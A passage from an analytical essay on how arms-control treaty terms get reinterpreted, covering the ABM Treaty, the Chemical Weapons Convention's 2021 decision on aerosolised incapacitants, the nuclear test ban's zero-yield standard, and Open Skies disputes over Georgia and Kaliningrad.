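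The 150-kiloton cap prevented reinterpretation in the strict sense, since neither government could claim that a 300-kiloton test was legal. But the treaty lacked an agreed way to determine whether a test had exceeded the cap. Each government chose its own formula for estimating yields, and the United States chose a cautious one that led it to accuse the Soviet Union of violations for years, even though the Soviet Union was probably complying.

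### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty had created a permanent body for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. According to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, it considered compliance questions, ambiguous situations, procedures for dismantling weapons, changes in the strategic situation and proposed amendments. Each government appointed a commissioner. The commissioners met in private and could publish their proceedings only if both consented. They worked by consensus, so each side had a veto. Privacy made it easier to discuss secret weapons and to correct a doubtful practice without admitting it publicly, but it also kept legislators and allies from learning what the two sides had settled.

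The commission could be useful when both governments wanted an answer. Article VI of the treaty prohibited testing air defences and other non-ABM systems "in an ABM mode", but did not define the phrase. In 1972 the United States issued its own definition, which covered, for example, firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a long-range missile, but this did not bind the Soviet Union. In 1978 the two governments adopted an agreed statement with common criteria. Its text was still classified in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, and each government applied the criteria to its own tests. Outsiders therefore could not check the criteria or how either government applied them.

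The commission failed to resolve the dispute over the radar near Krasnoyarsk. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed the radar under construction, far from the border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a purpose exempt from the rule.

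The treaty treated a radar as large if its power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. This threshold was meant to prevent disputes over which radars were restricted, but the treaty also made an exception based on a radar's purpose. The threshold therefore didn't settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which everyone agreed was large, because the disagreement was about what it was for.

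In the commission, the Soviet side could repeat its explanation indefinitely. In 1988 the United States warned that it might declare a material breach. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty. Gorbachev's wish for better relations and new arms agreements probably contributed more to the reversal than six years of private meetings did.

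The Federation of American Scientists' *Clarifying ABM Treaty Ambiguities* (1987) proposed limiting each country to perhaps fifteen large radar faces, setting a maximum distance from the border (for instance, 350 kilometres), and defining the term "space-tracking radar". These rules would have left less to argue about, since it is much easier to establish from a satellite photograph where a radar is than what its owner intends to do with it.

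### What counts as a component

In early 1987 Nitze and Rhinelander, who disagreed about the broad reading, met at the State Department. The department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that neither thought the broad reading was the central issue. Rhinelander thought the real question was "what is a component". Even the narrow reading banned only "ABM systems or components" in the air or in space, and the treaty did not specify how powerful a laser or telescope had to be to count as a component.

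The Pentagon, for example, was fitting a Boeing 767 with an infrared telescope to track incoming warheads. The Reagan administration argued that the aircraft was not a component because it could not stay in the air long enough, had limited computing power and could not do the whole job of a radar by itself. The Federation answered that an early American missile defence had used four kinds of radar, none of which did the whole job, so by that argument it had contained no radar components. The Federation conceded, however, that the treaty's text did not clearly favour either side.

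The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had suggested a numerical threshold for each new technology. Both countries could test freely below the threshold and would agree on what counted as testing in an ABM mode above it. Sensors would be unrestricted unless they were tested together with a weapon. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports at second hand that Roald Sagdeev, a leading Soviet space scientist, wanted to update the treaty's three categories so that "radars" included all sensors, "launchers" included space stations and "interceptors" included directed-energy weapons.

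The Federation published possible figures in September 1987:

| Technology | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Lasers | A brightness (how tightly the beam concentrates its power) of 10¹⁹ watts per steradian |
| Laser mirrors, space telescopes and the windows of airborne telescopes | An area of 5 square metres |
| Interceptors tested above 40 km | No approach within 10 km of a target at more than 10 metres per second |
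| Interceptors tested below 40 km | The treaty's deployment limits apply if the closing speed exceeds 4 km per second |

The limit of 10 metres per second was high enough to let crewed spacecraft dock. The other figures involved harder compromises. Brightness is a good measure of what a laser can do to a missile, but the other side might need monitoring stations near the laser to measure it. A mirror's area is easier to see from a satellite but is a poorer guide to what the weapon can do. Rapid progress was also a problem, because American military lasers had become about a hundred times brighter every five years. At that rate, a laser a thousand times too dim would reach the threshold in seven and a half years. The parties would have had to keep revising the list to preserve the five to ten years' warning that the Federation hoped for before anyone could deploy a working weapon.

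The two sides never started talks on thresholds. A working group met at the Geneva arms talks from January 1987, but a presidential directive barred the American delegation from discussing in detail what the treaty allowed. The Federation reported that the delegates could only restate the broad reading. The administration had a reason to avoid thresholds, since agreeing on them would have meant accepting limits on testing that it claimed did not exist.

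### The 1997 demarcation agreements

The two sides did agree on numbers ten years later, to close a different gap in the treaty. Iraq's missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War increased American interest in defences against shorter-range missiles, known as theatre missile defences. The ABM Treaty did not limit these directly, but Article VI forbade giving them the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" and did not define that term. The shortest-range Soviet missile that the 1972 agreements had treated as strategic could fly only 1,400 km. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km, so a defence designed to stop it might fall under the treaty.

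When talks began in the commission in 1993, the United States wanted an interceptor to count as an ABM weapon only if a test had shown that it could destroy a missile flying faster than 5 km per second. Modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 km per second. Russia also wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 km per second, because it feared that a fast interceptor could threaten its missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. Russia's limit would have allowed the US Army's main new interceptor, which flew at about 2.8 km per second, but not the designs the Navy was considering, which reached 4 to 4.8 km per second.

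Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled on a compromise in March 1997. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed it on 26 September as two agreed statements:

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Longest range of target | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Based in space | Not in this category, since the parties agreed to treat all space-based interceptors as faster | Banned |
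| Status if a system meets these conditions | Automatically outside the ABM Treaty's limits | Each country judges its own system, using the classified criteria of 1978 |

The numerical limits settled the easier cases. For faster interceptors, which worried Russia most, each country still decided for itself whether its own systems were lawful, and the United States had already cleared the Navy's system in an internal review. The parties promised to consult each other in the commission about any concerns. The agreement was meant to remove a dispute, but even before it entered into force, people disagreed about what this promise meant. The Clinton administration insisted that it gave Russia no veto, but some Russian observers thought the two countries had to agree that a system was lawful before the United States could deploy it.

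Some American critics mistook the figure of 3 km per second for a speed limit, when it only divided the two categories. Arms control advocates objected with better reason that an interceptor tested against targets moving at 5 km per second might also hit some moving at 7. They also disliked the parties' promise not to deploy theatre defences that posed a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. That wording seemed to allow theatre defences some ability to shoot down strategic missiles, but Article VI prohibited giving them any.

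### Why the agreements never took effect

The Clinton administration at first described the talks as an effort to "clarify" the treaty, which would not have needed the Senate's consent. Many members of Congress disagreed. In 1995 the House of Representatives tried to settle the matter alone. Its version of a defence bill declared that a system fell outside the ABM Treaty unless someone had tested it against a target faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. If this had become law, the United States would have imposed its own opening position on a treaty with another country. The final bill instead required the president to send the Senate any agreement with stricter criteria.

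In 1997 the administration gave way and promised to submit the demarcation agreements to the Senate. It also had to submit a memorandum naming the four former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty, and the documents could enter into force only together. Opponents of the treaty could therefore attack all of it by voting against the memorandum. Clinton decided to wait until the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton never sent the package to the Senate.

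The Senate's role in treaty-making, which had helped senators resist Reagan's unilateral reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty, now hindered a change that both governments wanted. The Congressional Research Service noted that some senators who supported the treaty also insisted on a vote, to protect the Senate's constitutional role.

### Leaving the treaty, 2001 to 2002

By 2000 the United States wanted more than theatre defences. In January the Clinton administration proposed an amendment that would let each country build a limited national defence. The American system would start with up to 100 interceptors in Alaska. The administration acknowledged that its plan would violate the existing treaty. Russia did not agree to the amendment.

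In May 2001 President George W. Bush called for moving beyond the constraints of the ABM Treaty. In July a Pentagon review group found that planned tests might soon violate it, for example by using ship-based radars to track long-range missiles. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz promised to postpone or modify any test that would break the treaty, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States would not violate it, although officials could have argued for a looser reading of "component" or "ABM mode". Talks with Russia failed, and on 13 December Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

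The earlier disputes arguably led to this result. The Clinton administration had formally abandoned the broad reading in 1993, the Senate never received the 1997 update, and Russia rejected the 2000 amendment. A president who wanted to test and build missile defences had few lawful options left, and Bush chose withdrawal, which needed nobody's consent.

But Bush wanted to protect the whole country, starting with ground-based rockets. Articles I and III prohibited this under every reading that an American government had put forward. The broad reading covered only tests of new technology, and the 1997 agreements covered only theatre defences. Only the 2000 amendment would have met part of his aim, and even that might not have kept him in the treaty. NTI reports that by November 2001 his administration preferred leaving, alone or together with Russia, to keeping any limits on future defences.

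Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. The administration cited new missile threats, and its supporters pointed to North Korea. Many Republicans had opposed the treaty on principle for years. In 1995 thirteen Republican senators wrote to Clinton that a Cold War treaty should not be the cornerstone of American security. Leaving also carried less risk in 2001 than in 1985, when the treaty restrained a rival superpower whose missile defences the United States had more reason to fear. President Putin called the withdrawal a "mistake" but said it did not threaten Russian security. Russia's main response was to abandon START II, which had never entered into force, the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

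The failed updates therefore probably contributed to the American withdrawal without being its main cause. The withdrawal fits the earlier prediction that states leave when they would lose little by doing so. It also shows that a clear prohibition can influence how a state escapes a limit. The ban on nationwide defence left so little room for a new reading that Bush had to leave openly, which gave Russia six months' notice.

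## A policing exemption and an undefined explosion, 1993 to 2026

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide missile defence so clearly that the United States had to withdraw to avoid the ban. The negotiators of two later treaties knowingly left an important term undefined. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement" without defining the phrase, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion" without defining an explosion. In 2021 the Convention's members narrowed the law-enforcement exemption by majority vote. For the test ban, governments have instead relied on separate national statements about what it covers.

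### The policing exemption

The Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if its action on the body can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The Convention also lists specific chemicals, but mainly to determine what states must declare and inspectors must check. The ban therefore covers a new poison from the day someone makes it, which avoids the trouble that the phrase "currently consisting of" caused in the ABM Treaty. But the ban's scope then depends heavily on what counts as a permitted purpose.

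One of them is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Article II defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects appear quickly and soon wear off. Because "including" suggests that law enforcement covers more than riot control, a government can argue that its police may use stronger chemicals too. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects that view and wants the chemicals police use as weapons limited to riot control agents, according to slides by Dando (2020).

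In October 2002, armed Chechens held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces filled the building with an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, then stormed it. The chemicals killed 125 people. *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022) describes this as the only large-scale use of such an aerosol up to that time. Ending a siege is law enforcement on almost any definition, but it is harder to argue that the type and quantity of the chemicals were consistent with that purpose.

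These chemicals include anaesthetics, sedatives and opioids such as fentanyl, which doctors can use safely because they control the dose, as no one can with an aerosol. Suppose a lethal dose is ten times the dose that makes a person unconscious. If people near a vent breathe in ten times as much as people at the back of the hall, an amount just large enough to make those at the back unconscious will kill those near the vent. In 2018 the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention, warned that the safety margin could be very low, citing uneven spread, differences between people and the need for the chemical to act fast.

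The exemption could also shelter military work. A government that develops such an aerosol for its police must produce the chemical, design devices to spread it and train people to use them, and an army could use the same equipment. The U.S. State Department reported that the campaign for the 2021 decision was partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals "for offensive purposes". In return, Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) cites a 2000 study in which Pennsylvania State University researchers assessed 32 drugs as possible "calmative" weapons. It also acknowledges that the United States has officially denied developing or holding incapacitating chemicals since 2013.

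### From a Swiss paper to a vote

Switzerland first raised the problem formally at the OPCW in 2008, and Australia joined it as a leading advocate in 2014. In October 2019, 23 states including the United States proposed a draft "understanding", as Walker-Nederkoorn told the organisation's Executive Council (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*, 2019). The states wanted the Council to recommend it and the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, to adopt it in 2020.

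The process took a year longer than planned, and the sponsors revised the text repeatedly. On 11 March 2021 Russia asked the Council to postpone the matter to its next session. The Council rejected the request by 27 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (OPCW, 2021). It then approved the draft by 28 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. India and Pakistan, which had supported the delay, abstained.

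The Conference followed on 1 December, voting 85 in favour and 10 against, with 33 abstaining, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). In a summary of the session in *OPCW*, Quinn explains that matters of substance need two-thirds of the members "present and voting". Abstentions do not count under that formula, so 85 votes out of 95 were ample. If abstentions had counted, the sponsors would have been one vote short. The 85 states in favour were only 44 per cent of the Convention's 193 members. But not every abstention meant disagreement about the chemicals, because several states said they abstained from the session's votes to protest against the loss of consensus.

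### What the decision covers

*Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision by the OPCW's Conference, declares that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" and so falls outside the exemption. If such use is not a permitted purpose, then under Article II any chemical a state holds for it is a chemical weapon, which the Convention forbids the state to develop, produce or stockpile. The decision also notes that munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such aerosols would count as chemical weapons.

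The Conference did not define "law enforcement" or list the chemicals covered. The preamble describes them as acting primarily on the central nervous system, with effects "not usually confined to sensory irritation of a temporary nature". The decision does not cover darts, injections or other ways of delivering the same drugs, or chemicals that act on other systems of the body. The Red Cross and researchers at Bradford University wanted both banned. The Conference also did not settle the general question of whether police may use only riot control agents, so states can still use the argument from "including" for anything the decision does not cover.

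The third paragraph leaves another opening. It bases the understanding on "the current state of scientific and technological progress" and includes a request that the scientific advisers keep reviewing the subject. That is sensible, because the sponsors' case depended on evidence about safety. But a government could later announce that it had developed a safe aerosol and that the understanding no longer applied. Nothing in the text keeps the present reading in place until the Conference adopts another.

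### Unclear terms and amendment by another name

In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, Russia's envoy, Shulgin (2021), told the Council that the sponsors were selling "a pig in a poke" because nobody could say which chemicals the text covered, or even roughly how many. After the Conference adopted the text, TASS quoted him as saying it covered about 10,000 chemicals, with uses in farming and medicine. Russia also argued that every chemical that affects the senses involves the central nervous system, because nerves carry the signal there. By that logic, the text would cover tear gas. The word "primarily" in the preamble mostly resolves this objection.

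Iran (2021) made a better objection. It accepted that fentanyls have a low safety margin but said that other drugs in the class do not, and claimed that the sedative flunitrazepam is less toxic than the tear gas CS. The scientific advisers had said only that these chemicals "can have" a very low margin, but the decision covers all of them. Any aerosol spreads unevenly, but how many people this kills depends on the drug, and the sponsors did not show that every drug in the class was too dangerous.

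Russia wanted the parties to define the terms, draw up a list and then amend the Convention. A list would have made the rule easier to apply, but it would also have encouraged states to argue that anything missing from it was legal, as Sofaer did with the ABM Treaty's list of components. Shulgin made nearly the same argument when he said that the Convention already listed the chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard, and that the new category had no basis in its annex.

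The choice of procedure also mattered, because under Article XV a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the Convention's main articles. By insisting on an amendment, the objectors were claiming a veto. China, Iran, Russia and Syria gave legal grounds for requiring an amendment in Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021). They argued that the decision changed the members' obligations, which made it an amendment in substance, and that the Conference had exceeded its powers. They concluded that the decision could have no legal effect on their rights.

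The sponsors denied that they were changing anything. Walker-Nederkoorn (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*, said that the text reaffirmed an existing understanding, created no new legal obligations and did not affect medicine or research. South Korea, another sponsor, said that the text created no obligations at all. The decision relies on Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to the Convention that the Council brings to it.

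This was therefore an amendment only if the exemption had previously covered these aerosols, in which case the Conference took away a right. Otherwise, the Conference only stated what the exemption already meant. The sponsors have the better case on the opioids, because the Convention already required the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with policing, and the theatre siege showed that such an aerosol can kill the people it is meant to save. Their case is weaker for the whole class. Russia's paper describes inhalation as the only way to subdue terrorists quickly and reversibly, which suggests that Russia wanted to keep the option.

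### What the decision binds dissenters to

A majority cannot fix a treaty's meaning for all parties unless the treaty gives it that power. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions on subsequent practice, a decision by a conference of parties counts as an agreement on interpretation only to the extent that the parties agree in substance. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 2014 of resolutions that the International Whaling Commission had passed without Japan's support. The ten states that voted against the 2021 decision clearly did not agree, so their silence cannot be treated as consent. Russia explicitly refused to align itself with the decision and, in Shulgin's explanation of the Council vote, urged other opponents and abstainers to do the same.

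The decision still has some legal weight. The Convention's members adopted it, whereas the General Assembly's 1969 resolution on tear gas came from a body outside the Protocol. It is evidence of how most voting parties read the text, and it gives the OPCW's staff an official position to work from. It also makes it hard for the 85 supporters to claim the exemption later. A dissenting state is still bound by the Convention, so it would have to show that its aerosol was consistent with law enforcement, despite a published scientific warning and the recorded view of 85 governments.

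Two days after the vote, Shulgin predicted that the decision would have no "political and practical" consequences. That is difficult to check, because a state would not announce the end of a secret programme. The larger disputes since then have concerned other parts of the Convention. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, from November 2025, cites more than 11,000 Ukrainian reports of Russian use of toxic chemicals since 2022, and says that OPCW staff had confirmed CS, a riot control agent, in samples from several incidents. The policing exemption would not cover such use, because the Convention bans riot control agents as a method of warfare. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government thanked the director-general for confirming that the Convention covers epibatidine, a toxin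 that its lists do not name, which undercuts the idea that the Convention covers only named chemicals.

The vote also added to division within the organisation. In November 2025, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese diplomat complained that members now call for votes too readily and that this threatens the tradition of consensus. The 2021 decision can explain only a small part of that division, because it was one of several contested votes, many of them about Syria.

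### How the test ban came to mean zero

A nuclear chain reaction is supercritical, meaning it grows, if each splitting atom causes on average more than one other atom to split. If the average is below one, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. Weapons scientists can study how plutonium behaves by squeezing it with ordinary explosives while keeping it subcritical. They can also let it go slightly supercritical for an instant, releasing nuclear energy equal to perhaps a few kilograms of TNT. The dispute is about whether that small release counts as a "nuclear explosion".

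When negotiations began in 1994, the nuclear powers wanted to keep some tests of this size but could not agree on a limit. Many countries without nuclear weapons opposed allowing any. In August 1995 France and then the United States backed a ban on explosions of any yield, and the other nuclear powers later accepted it. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the negotiating parties all understood the ban to cover any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. This is called the zero-yield reading, which is slightly misleading because even a subcritical experiment splits some atoms.

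The negotiators did not put this into the treaty. The American side had decided early that a technical definition was unnecessary and likely to cause problems. Presumably any definition would have required the nuclear powers to discuss weapon experiments in detail and reopen the bargaining over limits. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks, which required consensus, ended without reaching it in August 1996, and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September.

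The zero-yield reading is still the natural one. The treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion and sets no lower limit, so a party that wanted an exception would have to base it on the meaning of "explosion". It could argue that releasing energy equivalent to a few grams or kilograms of TNT inside a steel chamber is an experiment rather than an explosion. The treaty contains no agreed statement that other governments could cite in reply, so they would have to rely on the history of the talks and on what each nuclear power said publicly at the time. The lack of an agreed statement also left Karpov's assurance about "present or future components" open to dispute.

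### Charges and denials in 2025 and 2026

For years the State Department has accused Russia in its annual compliance reports of activities that show "a failure to adhere to the zero-yield standard". In the same passages, quoted by the Hoover Institution, the department is more cautious about China, expressing concern about secrecy at its Lop Nur test site and its past use of chambers that contain explosions. The April 2025 report repeated the charge against Russia but did not mention any recent Chinese test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

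On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were testing. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed negotiating forum in Geneva, that China had carried out a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020. In remarks printed by KRDO, he said that China had also prepared tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons, and he accused its military of hiding explosions "because it recognized these tests violate test ban commitments".

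If DiNanno is right about the motive, China was cheating rather than reinterpreting the ban, because it accepted the common meaning and concealed a breach. The older charge against Russia is closer to reinterpretation, since it alleges a looser standard in practice, but Russia has not publicly defended such a standard. Both governments deny carrying out tests with a nuclear yield, The Washington Times (2026) reported in March. China's foreign ministry called the American accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the accusation by 17 February. Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, presented what he called declassified details. China's ambassador rejected those too, according to Newsday.

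Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the alleged method, known as decoupling, weakens the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In October 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to improve detection of such tests. A critic quoted by TASS called the treaty "basically a fig leaf" because no one can detect the smallest explosions. He added that the treaty's monitoring organisation had acknowledged in February possible limits to its detection ability. A definition of "explosion" would not have solved this problem, because measurements can be disputed even when the rule is clear, as with the 150-kiloton cap.

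Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" could lead to a looser reading of the treaty. If Washington believes its rivals carry out tiny supercritical tests, an equal American programme could include them too. Each of the three governments could then defend its tests by pointing to the others, although none had openly argued that the treaty allows such tests.

### Remedies under a treaty not in force

The test ban enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association (2025), an American group that supports the treaty, reports that the Trump administration will not ask the Senate for consent. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 179 ratifications. It adds that Moscow blames Washington for the delay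 and that the American approach has put the voluntary moratorium on testing in doubt.

So a government that suspects a secret test cannot use most of the usual remedies. It cannot suspend the treaty over a material breach, because the treaty's test ban is not yet in force. It also cannot demand an on-site inspection, and the executive council that would rule on the request does not yet exist. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but only until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States has not formally withdrawn its signature, but it could argue that its refusal to seek ratification already makes that clear.

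The monitoring organisation operates in preparatory form. In November 2026 its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026) that talk of a return to testing alarmed him. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries were then practising on-site inspections in Namibia. Until the treaty enters into force, no one can send them to Lop Nur or to Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. The Arms Control Association has instead proposed technical talks among the five main nuclear powers on resolving concerns about very small tests at former test sites. Such measures would need only the consent of the governments concerned.

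### A majority vote against parallel statements

Parallel statements have one advantage over a vote, which can turn a vague difference into a declared one. No nuclear power openly rejects the zero-yield reading, whereas the ten states that voted against the 2021 decision now have a formal basis for ignoring it.

Even so, the vote has worked better. It produced a text that diplomats and inspectors can quote, and any dissenter has to defend its position against a common standard. The nuclear powers' statements leave each of them to judge its own experiments, with no joint forum for questioning the others'. Part of the difference is that the Chemical Weapons Convention is in force and has a working organisation. The test ban's members could not have held a comparable vote on "explosion", and a vote would not have made a tiny test easier to detect.

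The best time to settle the meaning of either term was before signature. By mid-1996 all five nuclear powers had accepted zero yield and could have recorded this in an agreed statement without describing their weapons. A similar statement would now need the consent of governments that accuse one another of testing or of looking for an excuse to test.

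## Open Skies flights and drone exports, 2010 to 2025

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention outvoted ten objectors in 2021, but the Open Skies Consultative Commission and the plenary of the Missile Technology Control Regime decide by consensus, so a single member can block any decision. Between 2010 and 2025, Russia reinterpreted the Treaty on Open Skies in ways that restricted observation flights over parts of its territory, and the United States reinterpreted the missile regime in ways that let it export more drones. Neither body settled whether these interpretations were correct.

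### A promise of access to all territory

Under the Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, the parties photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The treaty had 34 parties in 2020. Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, explains that parties may not declare any area or military site off limits, and may restrict or change a flight only because of weather or safety. Officials of the observed state travel on the aircraft, and every party can obtain the pictures. The cameras are allowed to resolve details down to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a battle tank from other armoured vehicles, according to Deep Cuts' *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Many parties have no satellites or other overhead pictures of their own.

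Each party has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year. The quota is 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for every other party. At the commission in Vienna, the parties agree each year on who will fly over whom. The commission also deals with cameras, aircraft and procedures, and normally resolves disagreements about them, though sometimes slowly. The Russian Foreign Ministry complains in *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) that in September 2013 the United States alone refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital cameras, and took eight months to change its mind.

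Article VI of the treaty makes one exception by requiring observation aircraft to stay at least 10 km from the border with any state that has not joined the treaty. The rule presumably protects countries that never agreed to be photographed from the air.

### The border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states. Most governments still regard them as part of Georgia, which is a party to the Open Skies Treaty. *Open Skies* (Frear, 2017) records that in May 2010 Russia refused to let a joint US-Romanian mission fly over the Russian land next to the two regions. Russia argued that both regions were now states that had not joined the treaty, so the treaty's ban on flying within 10 km of a non-party's border applied.

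This reading gave every word its usual meaning. All the parties agreed on what the rule required at the border of a non-party state, but they disagreed about whether the territory on the other side was such a state. The commission could not answer that question without taking a position on the outcome of the war. The Russian Foreign Ministry wrote that the treaty was not designed to settle political disagreements.

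The ministry also played down the effect, saying that the closed zones made up 0.02 per cent of Russian territory (about 3,400 square kilometres) and that some cameras could photograph them from outside. But the treaty opens all territory, and Georgia had good reason to want pictures of this strip.

Russia's later conduct weakened its legal argument. In April 2018 it lifted the restriction, but said it would make this permanent only if Georgia accepted Russian flights. Georgia did not, and in April 2019 Russia again refused access to the zones, this time to a mission by Sweden, Germany and the United States. The ministry had written that Russia "had to comply" with the 10 km rule after recognising the two regions. If the rule protected two neighbouring states, Russia was not entitled to trade that protection for access to Georgia.

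Georgia responded in April 2012 by suspending its obligations towards Russia, because it feared that accepting the 10 km limit would amount to recognising the two regions. The suspension resembled the remedy that Article 60 of the Vienna Convention gives to a party specially affected by a material breach, but Deep Cuts notes that the Open Skies Treaty does not let one party refuse another's flights. This let Russia accuse Georgia of a "blatant violation".

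For several years, the United States and its allies worked around the problem by claiming all of Georgia's passive quota early in the annual talks, which left no flight for Russia to request. Georgia continued to accept other missions, including three in 2016. The arrangement failed in the talks for 2018, apparently through confusion, and Russia was able to request a flight. Georgia objected. The commission needed consensus to distribute the year's flights and could not reach it, so none of the 34 members carried out a regular quota flight in 2018. Flights resumed in 2019 because Russia did not ask for one over Georgia.

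Frear proposed using geographical coordinates to define observation flights, so that they could resume without a decision on the status of the two regions. Russia and Georgia had used coordinates to define monitored trade corridors when Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, so that neither had to name the territory. The two countries had also flown over each other's territory in October 2009, with British participation, more than a year after Russia recognised the regions. But they had not agreed on a solution by the end of 2020.

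The same difficulty arose over Crimea, with the roles reversed. In 2014 Russia invited the other parties to observe the peninsula as part of missions over Russia. They declined because accepting would have implied that they recognised the annexation. They gave up pictures of an area they badly wanted to see in order to defend their own reading of the treaty.

### The 500 km limit over Kaliningrad

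Kaliningrad is a heavily militarised Russian region of about 15,000 square kilometres, cut off from the rest of Russia by Poland and Lithuania. Missions over it start from Kubinka, an airfield near Moscow. The treaty sets a maximum flight distance for each airfield. The Russian ministry gives Kubinka's limit as 5,500 km, while Deep Cuts gives it as 5,000 km. In 2014 a Polish mission flew so much of its permitted distance over Kaliningrad that it effectively stopped civilian flights to and from the region. Russia had approved the flight plan and had officials on board. Later that year Russia limited missions over Kaliningrad to 500 km.

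The ministry said that observers had flown back and forth over the region for about 1,600 km at a time, disrupting its only international airport, and that Russia had asked them to show restraint without success. It argued that a party may legally designate additional Open Skies airfields and set a maximum distance for each. It also cited an earlier commission decision and the separate flight distance the United States had set for Alaska.

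According to the ministry, a 500 km flight could reach any point in Kaliningrad and photograph 77 to 98 per cent of it, compared with 2.7 per cent of Alaska on one flight there. Those figures assume that the aircraft photographs the widest possible strip. To cover 15,000 square kilometres in 500 km, the strip has to be 30 km wide, with no overlap. A longer flight can photograph narrower strips from a lower altitude, where cloud is less likely to hide the ground.

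Other parties said the limit violated the treaty and reduced their coverage of an important military area. Deep Cuts found no treaty mechanism for such a unilateral limit but did not think the limit prevented effective observation. It also noted that the treaty already adjusts distances to the size of the territory, from 250 km for the Faroe Islands to 6,500 km for flights from two airfields in Russia's far north and east. Russia therefore had a reasonable case for a shorter distance but a weak case for imposing it alone. The safety exception lets a state change a particular flight, whereas the 500 km limit applied even when the airspace was empty.

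This dispute should have been easier to settle than the one over Georgia, because it concerned a flight distance rather than the existence of a state. Deep Cuts suggested an agreed distance for Kaliningrad, several short flights with breaks for civilian traffic, or a protocol in which the United States would drop its own limits in exchange. The treaty's commission had adopted none of these when the United States decided to leave the treaty. In February 2020, Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 km over the region, which the ministry called a goodwill gesture. Davis thought Russia might have timed the flight to influence the debate about American withdrawal.

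### Countermeasures and two departures

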